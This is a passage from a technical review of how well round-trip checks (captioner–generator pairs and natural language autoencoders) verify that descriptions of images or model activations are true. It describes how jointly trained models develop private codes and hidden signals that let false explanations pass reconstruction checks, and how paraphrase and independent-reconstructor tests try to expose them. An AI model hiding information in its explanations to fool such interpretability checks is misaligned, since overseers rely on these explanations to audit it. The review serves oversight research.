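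Describers and generators are linked more directly because image generators now learn from captions written by vision-language models. Early generators learned mainly from short texts found with images on the web. Yu and colleagues trace the change to DALL-E 3, whose developers used a model to write captions typically more than a hundred words long. Other generators followed, with PixArt-Alpha learning from captions by LLaVA, PixArt-Sigma from captions by Share-Captioner, and Stable Diffusion 3 from captions by CogVLM.

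Model-written captions often mention objects that aren't in the image. Yu and colleagues had LLaVA and Share-Captioner describe 400,000 web images and used GPT-4o to check the objects mentioned in a sample. It judged 17% of LLaVA's objects and 20% of Share-Captioner's to be absent from the image. The original web captions had a similar error rate, 19%, but they mentioned only about two objects each, compared with six or seven in the model-written ones.

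A generator trained on these captions can learn the captioner's pattern of errors. Suppose that 60 of 100 kitchen photographs show a refrigerator, and the captioner mentions a refrigerator for 40 of those 60 and for 10 of the 40 that don't show one. A generator that learned these frequencies exactly would draw a refrigerator for 80% of the captions that mention one (40 out of 50) and for 40% of those that don't (20 out of 50). With accurate and complete captions, the figures would be 100% and 0%. False claims and omissions both narrow the gap between these two rates, which the check relies on, and they narrow it most for the objects that the captioner most often gets wrong.

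This example is hypothetical, not a measured result from a round trip. Yu and colleagues did find that caption quality affected the pictures a generator produced after further training. The effect on a check would also depend on whether the captioner being tested makes errors like those of the captioner that supplied the training data. A describer and generator can share expectations without being trained together, but joint training can also lead them to develop a private code.

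### A verbalizer that reports its own knowledge

In a natural language autoencoder, the describer and the generator both start as copies of the target model, so they share nearly all of its knowledge. If the target model processes text about a country, the describer may name the country's currency because the activation contains it, or only because the describer's own weights store that fact.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two sources. They studied two older methods for describing activations. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a language model without special training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about the activations from a whole text. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B as both the target and the verbalizer.

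The first experiment repeated a standard test with questions such as which currency a country uses. LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model also scored 64% when it received the text and the question but no activations. The test therefore could not show that either method revealed information held in the target model.

Li and colleagues then invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so a person with a Japanese name might come from Japan. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, although the verbalizer had not been trained on the biographies. When the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer predicted them, accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer had given the typical answer for each name, like a captioner that adds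 a refrigerator to a kitchen, so its answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the facts the target had learned.

In the last version, both the people and their attributes were fictional, and Li and colleagues varied which model had learned the facts. These are the average scores over the six attributes.

| Which model had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
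| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |

A verbalizer that faithfully reported the target's knowledge would score well in the first row and zero in the second. The results were the reverse, and teaching the target the facts as well brought no improvement. The rows are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues used a larger set of people with fewer possible answers when they trained the verbalizer. Some of its correct answers may have been guesses from the ten or fewer values it had learned for each attribute, but even those guesses drew on the verbalizer's own knowledge.

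The study covers small models and question answering, and neither method is an NLA. Reconstruction gives an NLA some reason to describe the particular activation, while LIT's training does not. But the reconstructor is also a copy of the target. If an explanation mentions the state that contains Dallas, the reconstructor can supply Texas, and perhaps Austin, from its own knowledge. Adding "Austin" to the explanation may then barely change the reconstruction, whether or not the target had computed it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* cites Li and colleagues' result among the known problems with such explanations.

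The result also makes Anthropic's audit of the altered Haiku 3.5 harder to interpret, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model trained on the invented documents. Some of the useful explanations may have come from the verbalizer's memory of those documents instead of the activations. Such explanations would still help an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but they would be weaker evidence of what the model was thinking about when it produced the activations.

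### How often do different models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Averaged over every pair of models, the rate was 60% on HELM, where random choices among the wrong answers would agree 33% of the time, and 42% on Hugging Face, where they would agree 13% of the time.

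Part of this agreement comes from the questions. A well-designed question has a tempting wrong answer, which would attract unrelated models and people too. Agreement was even closer in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, often because one option was especially attractive. Tempting errors still threaten a round-trip check, because it can miss the refrigerator whenever both models add it, whether they do so because of similar training or because the photograph shows a tall white cupboard that looks like one.

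Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because both are right. Their measure is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, so more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

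Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which was scored against the correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between similarity and the judge's marks of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that a judge marks another model's wrong answer as right when it would give the same answer itself.

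These results apply most directly to round trips whose comparator is a judge model, such as GPT-4o in *RICO*. They involve only text and a short list of answers, whereas a captioner can make countless errors. They also do not measure how often an image generator draws the objects that a captioner tends to invent, and the refrigerator example depends on that rate.

### Repeating the round trip

One way to reveal shared expectations is to repeat the round trip many times, captioning each new picture to generate the next. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) did this with Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. They ran 100 deliberately varied prompts at seven settings for the randomness of the captions, which gave 700 loops of 100 rounds each. One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents,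 passed through people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious red room.

The final captions fell into just 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. More randomness made the captions vary more from round to round but led to much the same groups. The size of the changes between rounds leveled off after about 20 rounds.

The invented figures for the kitchen show how a loop can exaggerate a default. In this example, the captioner always reports correctly whether a refrigerator or an umbrella is in the picture. If none of the starting kitchens has a refrigerator, 80% have one after the first round and 94% after the third. If all of them have a red umbrella, 90% still have it after one round and 81% after two, but only 17% do in the long run. A single round trip is a good test for the umbrella, even though most pictures eventually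 lose it. The final picture in a loop therefore shows what the models tend to produce, but not how much a single trip distorts the source.

Hintze and colleagues' set-up probably added to the drift. They asked for captions of at most 50 words in "vivid, artistic terms", which leaves little room for detail and encourages dramatic lighting. They also started from prompts instead of photographs and did not test whether a false claim in a caption would be detected.

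*Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started from photographs instead, and compared loops for people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants. From the tenth round on, fewer than 40% of the pictures that had started with a toilet still showed one, and fire hydrants disappeared in a similar way. Yet by the study's measures of overall similarity, the toilet pictures were the most stable of the six groups, though the differences were small. A bathroom can look much the same without its toilet, so a whole-picture score may miss the loss of the object the photograph was chosen to show.

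### Would models from different developers solve the problem?

Using a describer, generator and comparator from different developers prevents a model from checking its own work, but the models can still share expectations. Most of the evidence above comes from pairs of models with different developers. LLaVA and Stable Diffusion, for example, together produced both the younger faces and the lighthouses. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers and still found that mistakes grew more alike as accuracy rose.

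Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a shared developer raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8, compared with 5 for the same difference in accuracy. Using a describer and a generator from different developers can therefore help, but less so if both are very accurate. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly stated link.

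Hintze and colleagues also tried every combination of four captioners and four image generators, with 40 loops for each. All 16 pairs ended in groups of similar pictures. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed from round to round, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. All four generators were versions of Stable Diffusion or close relatives with a similar design, so this result doesn't show that the generator hardly matters. A less closely related generator might have behaved differently.

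Some image models have different defaults. For "marriage" and "freedom", *ACVA-Bench* includes a picture by another model that avoids GPT-Image-2's usual motifs. But in its comparison of three models on "oath" and "promise", motifs such as clasped hands and rings recur. A second generator would help catch a false claim about an object if only the first generator draws that object by default, but not if both do.

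Adding more models and taking a vote has the same limit. In the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models tended to get the same questions wrong, and on those questions they could outvote the models that were right.

A verbalizer from a different developer shares less of the target's knowledge, but this creates another difficulty for activations, because the verbalizer must be able to interpret the target's vectors. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral, a Mistral model, to describe Llama's activations with LIT, it could hardly interpret them, scoring between 0% and 20% on the six kinds of question. Llama scored between 41% and 84% on its own activations.

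Models whose errors differ are still worth finding. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more if the two had made different mistakes beforehand, even after accounting for the gap in accuracy. The relevant test for a round-trip check is to give the generator captions that don't mention the objects the describer most often invents, and count how often the generator draws them anyway.

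## Can models trained together pass with wording only they understand?

When a describer and a generator share expectations, a false claim passes because it has little effect on the output. The generator draws the refrigerator whether or not the caption mentions one. Joint training allows a different failure, in which the round trip succeeds because of the false claim. Suppose a captioner and an image generator train together on photographs of dogs on sofas, and the captioner happens to write "beside a red ball" whenever the sofa is grey. Training compares the generator's picture with the photograph, so the generator learns to draw a grey sofa and no ball in response to these words. The picture then matches the photograph, but a person reading the caption would look for a ball. Such wording is called a *private code*. It is false or meaningless, and the generator can use it only because the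 two models trained together.

A reconstruction score does not reward a describer and generator trained together for using English rather than a code. Suppose the describer has to report which of 12 places a story happens in, and uses a different place name for each. There are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to match the names to the places, and only one is truthful, but a generator that has learned the matching can rebuild the place equally well under any of them. Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* relates this problem to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a signal means whatever the players have settled on using it for.

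Codes also distort the results of the claim-level test. Deleting the mention of the refrigerator from a caption barely changes the score, but deleting the ball in this example lowers it, because the ball was the generator's only sign that the sofa is grey. The test would therefore count the ball as a well-supported claim.

The caption systems described earlier train only the captioner, so they are less exposed to this problem than an NLA, which trains both models. A fixed generator cannot learn a new convention, though a captioner could still learn to exploit the generator's existing odd responses.

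### Details hidden in a map

An early case comes from CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate between two kinds of image. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography is the hiding of a message in something that looks ordinary.) One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and the other, G, turns a map into a photograph. Training rewards output that looks real and penalizes the difference between each image and its round-trip version:

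loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map.

Chu and colleagues found that photographs converted to maps and back kept details that the maps didn't visibly show. A map leaves out roof colours and the positions of trees, so many photographs fit the same map, and a round trip should lose these details. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map was plain grey there, yet the rebuilt photograph had the dots in the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other collections of images.

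Under magnification, the plain areas of the generated map varied slightly. A filter that increases local contrast revealed a fine texture that a real map did not have under the same filter. The next tests altered the map before translating it back into a photograph. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map did little harm, which suggests that most of the information lay in the faint texture rather than in the visible shapes.

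Chu and colleagues also pasted a tree into two different places in a photograph of a field and recorded how the map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of these changes to a different map did not always produce a tree.

G became more sensitive to hidden signals during training, which made it easier for F to use them. Chu and colleagues picked a photograph and searched for a small change to a map that would make G produce it. For almost any map, a change too faint to see was enough, and the size of the change needed fell as training went on. *StegoGAN* (2024), a later paper on image translation, links such signals to classes of object that appear in one kind of image but have no match in the other.

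A verbalizer and a reconstructor would have to hide information in the choice and order of words, or in false sentences that correspond to the truth in a consistent way. Unlike an image, text has no faint texture that could carry it.

### An NLA that started from false descriptions

As Šekrst and Geld emphasize, an NLA's readable English comes from the warm start and the KL penalty, not from the reconstruction objective. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, altered the descriptions that Claude writes for the warm start to see which faults the later training would correct. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and a fifth of its documents. With ordinary descriptions, their NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below Anthropic's 0.75.

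In one experiment, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to copy the sentence during the warm start, but it had disappeared from all the verbalizer's explanations within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. In another experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, as instructed, with comparisons such as "like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 rounds, 9% of the explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds 0.6% did. At the end, 2 out of 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed fondness for it.

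Zhang and Turner attribute this to the verbalizer's 150-token limit, since words uninformative about the activation took up room that informative ones could have used. Training therefore removes wording that doesn't help reconstruction, but it is still unclear what happens to false wording that does help.

To test this, the researchers told Claude to write descriptions in which every statement was false but related to the text. For a text advertising a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares the NLA that started from these descriptions with the ordinary NLA.

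| Descriptions in the warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start almost caught up with the ordinary NLA in reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims were still untrue. Reinforcement learning made its claims very slightly more accurate and the ordinary NLA's claims considerably less accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims on 1,000 texts outside the training set, giving partial credit for partly true claims. Zhang and Turner write "plausible" instead of "true" because a correct statement about a text may still misdescribe what the model is computing.

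They offer two possible reasons for the high FVE. One is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few correct words. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even inside a false sentence, and the NLA learned to do this too. One text, about exercise machines, broke off mid-word at "exer". The explanation wrongly described the text as a book but included "exer". A judge marks such a sentence as false, but the reconstructor can still use the correct fragment. Earlier work had found that removing an explanation's last paragraph, which deals with the final token, ruins the reconstruction, while removing both other paragraphs has little effect. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on last paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

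Alternatively, the false statements may follow a pattern. The details Claude invents depend on the text it is describing, so a reconstructor trained on thousands of them may learn to infer the text from them. For example, it could learn that an invented mention of Portuguese fishing villages indicates a text about a traditional craft. Zhang and Turner compare this with subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's preferences among numbers also picks up that model's preference for a particular animal.

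Both mechanisms may have contributed, but only the pattern of inventions would be a private code. One way to separate them would be to give the false explanations to the ordinary NLA's reconstructor, because it could still use a correct final word but was never trained on the pattern. The experiment covers only one small model, so larger NLAs may behave differently.

### Codes in stories with known facts

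Dingeto swapped reconstructors in this way, in a setting where nobody has to judge what is true. A program wrote short stories from a template with blanks for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained small language models on 120,000 of these stories, then trained NLAs to describe an activation from the middle of a story. By that point the name, place and object have appeared but not the activity or ending, so the activation cannot contain the last two. A second template, set in a marketplace, had the same structure.

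In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. In the NLA's explanation, she is at a market with a mirror, and later paints and finds a shell. The explanation scored 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed one word of the explanation at a time and measured how far the score fell.

| Word in the explanation | Correct word | Fall in score when changed |
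|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the only true one. It depended most on "paint", although the activation could not have contained information about the activity. The verbalizer had no true word for that blank, so it could use the blank to encode other information.

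Codes appeared in all five standard runs, three with the first template and two with the marketplace. The share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. This happened even though these NLAs had a warm start from correct descriptions.

To check that the codes were private to the pair, Dingeto trained another reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. Changing claims in coded blanks affected the score for 53% to 89% of the claims with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% with the independent one. Whole explanations also scored 0.17 to 0.38 lower with the independent reconstructor. It remained sensitive to true claims, which it would not have done if it were simply worse. Dingeto repeated the test with an independent reconstructor trained on differently phrased descriptions, and the results differed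 by only about 0.05.

This is strong evidence that ordinary NLA training can produce codes, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens in practice. The language models had only eight layers, and each blank had at most 20 possible words. A real explanation can convey the same information truthfully in many more ways. Dingeto saw a similar sign in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words the verbalizer stated, but only 6% of the stated words were true. These two figures could reflect a code, but they could also arise if the false words were close in meaning to the right ones.

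### Rewording the explanations of released NLAs

Researchers have looked for codes in larger NLAs mainly by rewording the explanations. If the information lies in particular words or their arrangement, a paraphrase should destroy it, much as JPEG compression destroyed the signal in the maps. The explanations from the Claude NLAs survived paraphrasing and translation into French. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that shuffling the bullet points reduced FVE only slightly, and that the losses from all three changes did not grow during training. They conclude there is little evidence of hidden messages but think enough further training would probably produce them.

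Two other rewrites, shortening the explanation to two or three sentences and removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected these losses because both rewrites discard information. But two contradictory claims cannot both be true, so the loss from removing contradictions may mean that some false claims were helping the reconstructor.

Dingeto ran a wider set of changes on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

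| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

A code in exact words would have produced a large loss from synonyms, but most of the score survived them.

Denamganaï tested 60 conversations and found little evidence of a private convention, though he had expected one. When an outside model paraphrased an explanation, the rebuilt vector typically moved only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation. The reconstructor picked the right activation out of 40 candidates 91.7% of the time, both before and after paraphrasing.

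Some signs of a convention remained. About one rewrite in twenty moved the vector by more than 25% of that distance, and nothing in the text showed which ones would. The outside model's paraphrases also did more damage than an equal amount of rewording with substitutes that the verbalizer had ranked highly (a difference of 7.3 percentage points, p = 0.041). The test may also be too lenient, because the outside model and the NLA both derive from Qwen2.5-7B and could share habits of wording.

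Shuffling the words moved the vector by 15.2%, and Denamganaï infers that any convention depends more on word order than on word choice. But shuffling also damages plain English, where word order shows things like who lent a book to whom. A loss from shuffling, in his test or Dingeto's, is therefore weak evidence for a code. Anthropic's test is a better test of order because its bullet points can be rearranged without changing their meaning.

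Readers outside the pair can also use the explanations. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, the judge model used them to pick out real continuations. Much of the information must therefore be in ordinary English, although a code could still carry finer details.

### Why surviving a paraphrase does not make a claim true

Paraphrasing a description changes its words but keeps its meaning, so if the score doesn't drop, the reconstructor was using the meaning. The description can still be false. "The text mentions King Jungjong" and "a king called Jungjong appears in the text" are equally false if he doesn't appear, but both point the reconstructor towards Korean history. The false claim helps because it is close to the truth, not because the models share a private code.

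A code can also depend on the meaning of words rather than their exact form. Suppose a verbalizer learns to describe every forest as a market, and its reconstructor learns to turn that description back into an activation for a forest. If the reconstructor treats "bazaar" much like "market", paraphrasing will barely change the score and won't reveal the code. An independent reconstructor would reveal it by producing an activation for a market, which wouldn't match the original. The NLA that Zhang and Turner started from false descriptions may contain codes of this kind, because its reconstructor could have learned which kinds of invented content go with which kinds of text.

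The table gives the result that each test should produce, by this reasoning, for claims that pass for different reasons.

| Claim | Delete it | Paraphrase it | Use an independent reconstructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, but both models expect it | Little change | Little change | Little change if the new model expects it too |
| False, a code in exact words | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
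| False, a code in the meaning | Score falls | Little change | Score falls |
| False, but close to the truth | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| True, and the reconstructor uses it | Score falls | Little change | Little change |

The last two rows are the same, so these tests cannot distinguish a true claim from a similar false one, apart from the weak preference for true claims that deletion showed earlier.

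## What makes the check sensitive to single claims?

To distinguish true claims from similar false ones, researchers have tried changing the comparison, the reward, the evidence the reward is based on, or the model being described.

### Comparing a description with its rivals

Scoring a rival description as well as the original, and subtracting, removes most of the reconstruction errors that the two have in common. For a source x, a description z and a rival z′ that differs in one claim, the margin is:

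m = s(x, G(z)) − s(x, G(z′))

A positive margin favours the original claim. A shared random seed makes the generator more likely to give the sofa the same wrong colour both times, in which case the colour does not affect the margin.

Averaging over several pairs of pictures reduces the effect of chance. Suppose the margin varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.04. One pair cannot reveal a claim with an effect of 0.02, but the average of 16 pairs has a standard error of 0.04/√16 = 0.01.

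Averaging doesn't help an NLA in this way, because its reconstructor returns the same vector every time it reads the same text. One could instead average over paraphrases of both versions, but this might take a great many paraphrases, because in Denamganaï's experiment a light paraphrase changed the reconstruction far more than a false claim did. Adding rivals did not fix the test either. When the original explanation was compared with up to eight rivals at once, Denamganaï found that the reconstructor ranked it first in 26% to 37% of cases, depending on how many claims the rivals were meant to falsify. Guessing among nine descriptions would succeed 11% of the time, and more often where the judge had removed some of the rivals. A comparison with rivals can only measure whatever response the generator already has to the claim.

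Dingeto tried to create this sensitivity by turning the test into a reward that was higher when the reconstruction depended on individual clauses in the verbalizer's output. Dingeto trained the verbalizer both by reinforcement learning and by rejection sampling, which keeps only the best-scoring outputs as training examples. The reward rose with both methods, but a separate audit of single claims found no improvement at any threshold. The verbalizer had merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted but not how well each claim was grounded.

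### Flow-NLA: rewarding more than one best guess

In an ordinary NLA, the reconstructor outputs a single vector. When the activation could point either right or left, the two possibilities average to zero, so the true word "horizontal" receives no reward. In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and reward explanations that help it remove the noise.

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations z of the same activation.
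2. The program mixes the rescaled activation x with random noise ε to get x_t = a_t x + b_t ε, where a_t² + b_t² = 1. A larger b_t means more noise.
3. The reconstructor receives the noisy activation, the noise level and one explanation, and estimates the noise. (It actually predicts a combination of noise and activation, from which the noise estimate ε̂ follows.)
4. The program adds up the squared errors over a wide range of noise levels to get the explanation's reward.
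5. Reinforcement learning makes the explanations with the highest rewards more likely, and the reconstructor trains on the same explanations.

The reward is:

R = −½ ∫ average of ‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, λ, z)‖² dλ

Here λ = log(a_t²/b_t²) is the log signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 (almost pure noise) to 8 (almost clean). R is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the explanation, up to a term that is the same for every explanation.

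The four-direction example shows what the noisy copy adds. Suppose the activation points right, at (1, 0), and the noise moves it to (0.55, 0.50), about as close to "up" as to "right". With noise 0.6 times as strong as the signal, Bayes' rule gives the estimates below. The first two rows are Lek and colleagues' example, and the third adds a false explanation.

| Explanation | Best estimate of the activation | Squared error |
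|---|---|---|
| None | (0.48, 0.41) | 0.44 |
| "Horizontal" (true) | (0.91, 0) | 0.01 |
| "Vertical" (false) | (0, 0.88) | 1.78 |

The noisy copy already makes "left" unlikely, and "horizontal" rules out "up", so the two together identify the direction. Over all noise levels, "horizontal" gains about log 2 over an uninformative explanation, which is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question. Under the old reward, neither word changed the average loss.

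The false word scores poorly here only because the reconstructor interprets it in its ordinary sense. If training led the two models to use "vertical" for horizontal activations, denoising would reward that code as highly as a true description. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward favours claims that help predict the activation, not claims that the text supports, so experiments are needed to determine whether it reduces false claims.

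The choice of noise level matters, as it did for diffusion classifiers. An early version of the reward used a single random level. With very little noise, matched and mismatched explanations differed by only 0.003, because the reconstructor could recover the activation without using the explanation. With almost pure noise they differed by 0.625, but the reward then becomes the same as the old one. In the final version, about 96% of the variation used to rank explanations comes from the middle half of the noise range.

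Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three open models and had a judge model evaluate the explanations. The first two columns show results from the usefulness tests described earlier, and the third shows how well the judge predicted whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Target and reward | Properties | Continuation | Response | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per explanation |
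|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 79.7% | 97.6% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 84.2% | 96.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary | 77.5% | 96.0% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

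Usefulness hardly changed on average, while the share of unsupported claims fell by 9 to 17 percentage points and writing defects fell by a third to a half. Vaguer writing could produce the same result, but it is probably not the main reason, because the explanations still distinguished closely related texts almost as well as before, with a small loss for Qwen and Gemma.

Most of the claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the deterioration that the ordinary reward causes, and late in training its rate of unsupported claims was near or below its starting level. The earlier cautions about the judge model and differences in how Lek and colleagues ran the models also apply here.

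The method is also harder to train. Each explanation needs scoring at many noise levels. The rewards also shift as the reconstructor learns, so Lek and colleagues score with a slowly changing average of its recent versions. They abandoned an earlier reward based on generated activations because those activations became too similar to each other while FVE was still rising.

### Rewarding claims that a judge can verify

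If no reconstruction reward guarantees true claims, training can bring in the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had finished their usual 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more with an extra reward from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge reads the text up to the activation and four continuations that the target might have written. It then scores each explanation s from 1 to 9, and training adds this amount to the reconstruction reward:

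0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

Bazzani and Mossing chose the small multiplier so that the judge accounts for about half of the variation in reward. Specific, correct claims raise the reward most, errors lower it sharply, and vague but true statements add almost nothing.

Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and most other abilities did not measurably decline. At the usual batch size, the 50 rounds require about 12,800 calls to the judge, each covering eight explanations.

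The reward has to be applied only briefly. In an earlier experiment, Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, and the explanations became vague and hedged. For example, one text announced an event for a university's Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the constant penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is safer but much less informative. When the reward was applied briefly, a judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The captioners in *CCCaption* faced a similar trade-off between completeness and correctness, so that method rewards completeness separately.

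The supervised NLAs did get worse in one respect. When Bazzani and Mossing added a vector for a concept to the target's activations, the supervised NLAs' explanations mentioned the concept less often. This is probably because the concept is in the activation but not in the text, and a verbalizer trained to agree with the text has learned to leave such things out. Lek and colleagues avoided supervision from the text because they expected it to steer explanations away from what only the activation contains, which may be the most valuable part for an auditor.

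The judge also has no effect on claims about the model's inner state, which it neither rewards nor penalizes under its instructions. An explanation could become very reliable about Korean history and stay as unreliable as before about whether the model suspects a test. A reader who finds the historical claims correct may then trust the claims about the model's inner state too much.

### Training the model to stay readable

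Dingeto changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer or the reconstructor. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to one layer of the target during its own training. Each predictor has to read off a chosen fact, such as whether a particular word occurred in the recent text. The target then minimizes:

loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

The weight w sets how much readability counts. The model cannot lower the prediction loss by making up a code with a verbalizer, because the correct answers come from the text.

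After training, Dingeto does not use these predictors as evidence, since they might have adapted to the model, and instead fits a new linear probe to the activations. An auditor can then check the verbalizer's explanation against this probe. If the explanation includes a word that the probe does not detect, the claim is suspect.

In the small models trained on template stories, new NLAs described the chosen facts almost perfectly and developed no codes in any of five runs. On Pythia-160M, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the same model without RECAP. (AUC is the probability that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.) The probe also stayed reliable when explanations were altered to make the reconstruction score misleading, but without RECAP it did no better than chance.

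The explanations improved less than the probe. On Pythia, the share of the verbalizer's stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%. Neither larger reconstructors nor a direct reward for truth brought the explanations up to the probe's level, so the probe is more reliable, and the explanations are at most a list of claims to check with it.

For 64 chosen words, the language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 nats, about 1% in perplexity, which was within the margin of error. For 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 15% to 22% in perplexity. RECAP did not help with words outside the list, where the AUC was 0.66 with it and 0.70 without it. A developer also has to build the method into training and keep it there, because the content becomes unreadable again after a few hundred steps without the predictors. A probe shows what an activation stores but doesn't show how the model uses it,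 and when Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

Predictors can also fail despite a low loss. In a first attempt with 512 words, they reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", because most of the words were absent from any given text. Only the new probe showed that nothing had become readable.

### Looking at the source directly

When a description is of a photograph, a detector can check each claim directly against the image. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025) describes the simplest version of this check. It shortens a sentence such as "There is also a handbag visible in the scene" to "There is a handbag", then asks a vision-language model whether the statement is correct according to the image. The score is the model's probability of answering "yes". Each statement needs a separate call, which causes delays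 in real-time use, so the paper also trains small, fast classifiers on the captioner's word probabilities.

HalDec-Bench shows where such questioning is weak. Saito and colleagues gave each detector the image and one sentence at a time and asked for a score from 0 to 100. For BLIP and TripletCLIP, two models trained mainly to match images with text, detection performance averaged 52.6 and 52.0, barely above the chance level of 50. Even strong detectors did poorly on errors in the number of objects and the direction they face. Text-to-image models also struggle with both, so a round trip may miss these errors too.

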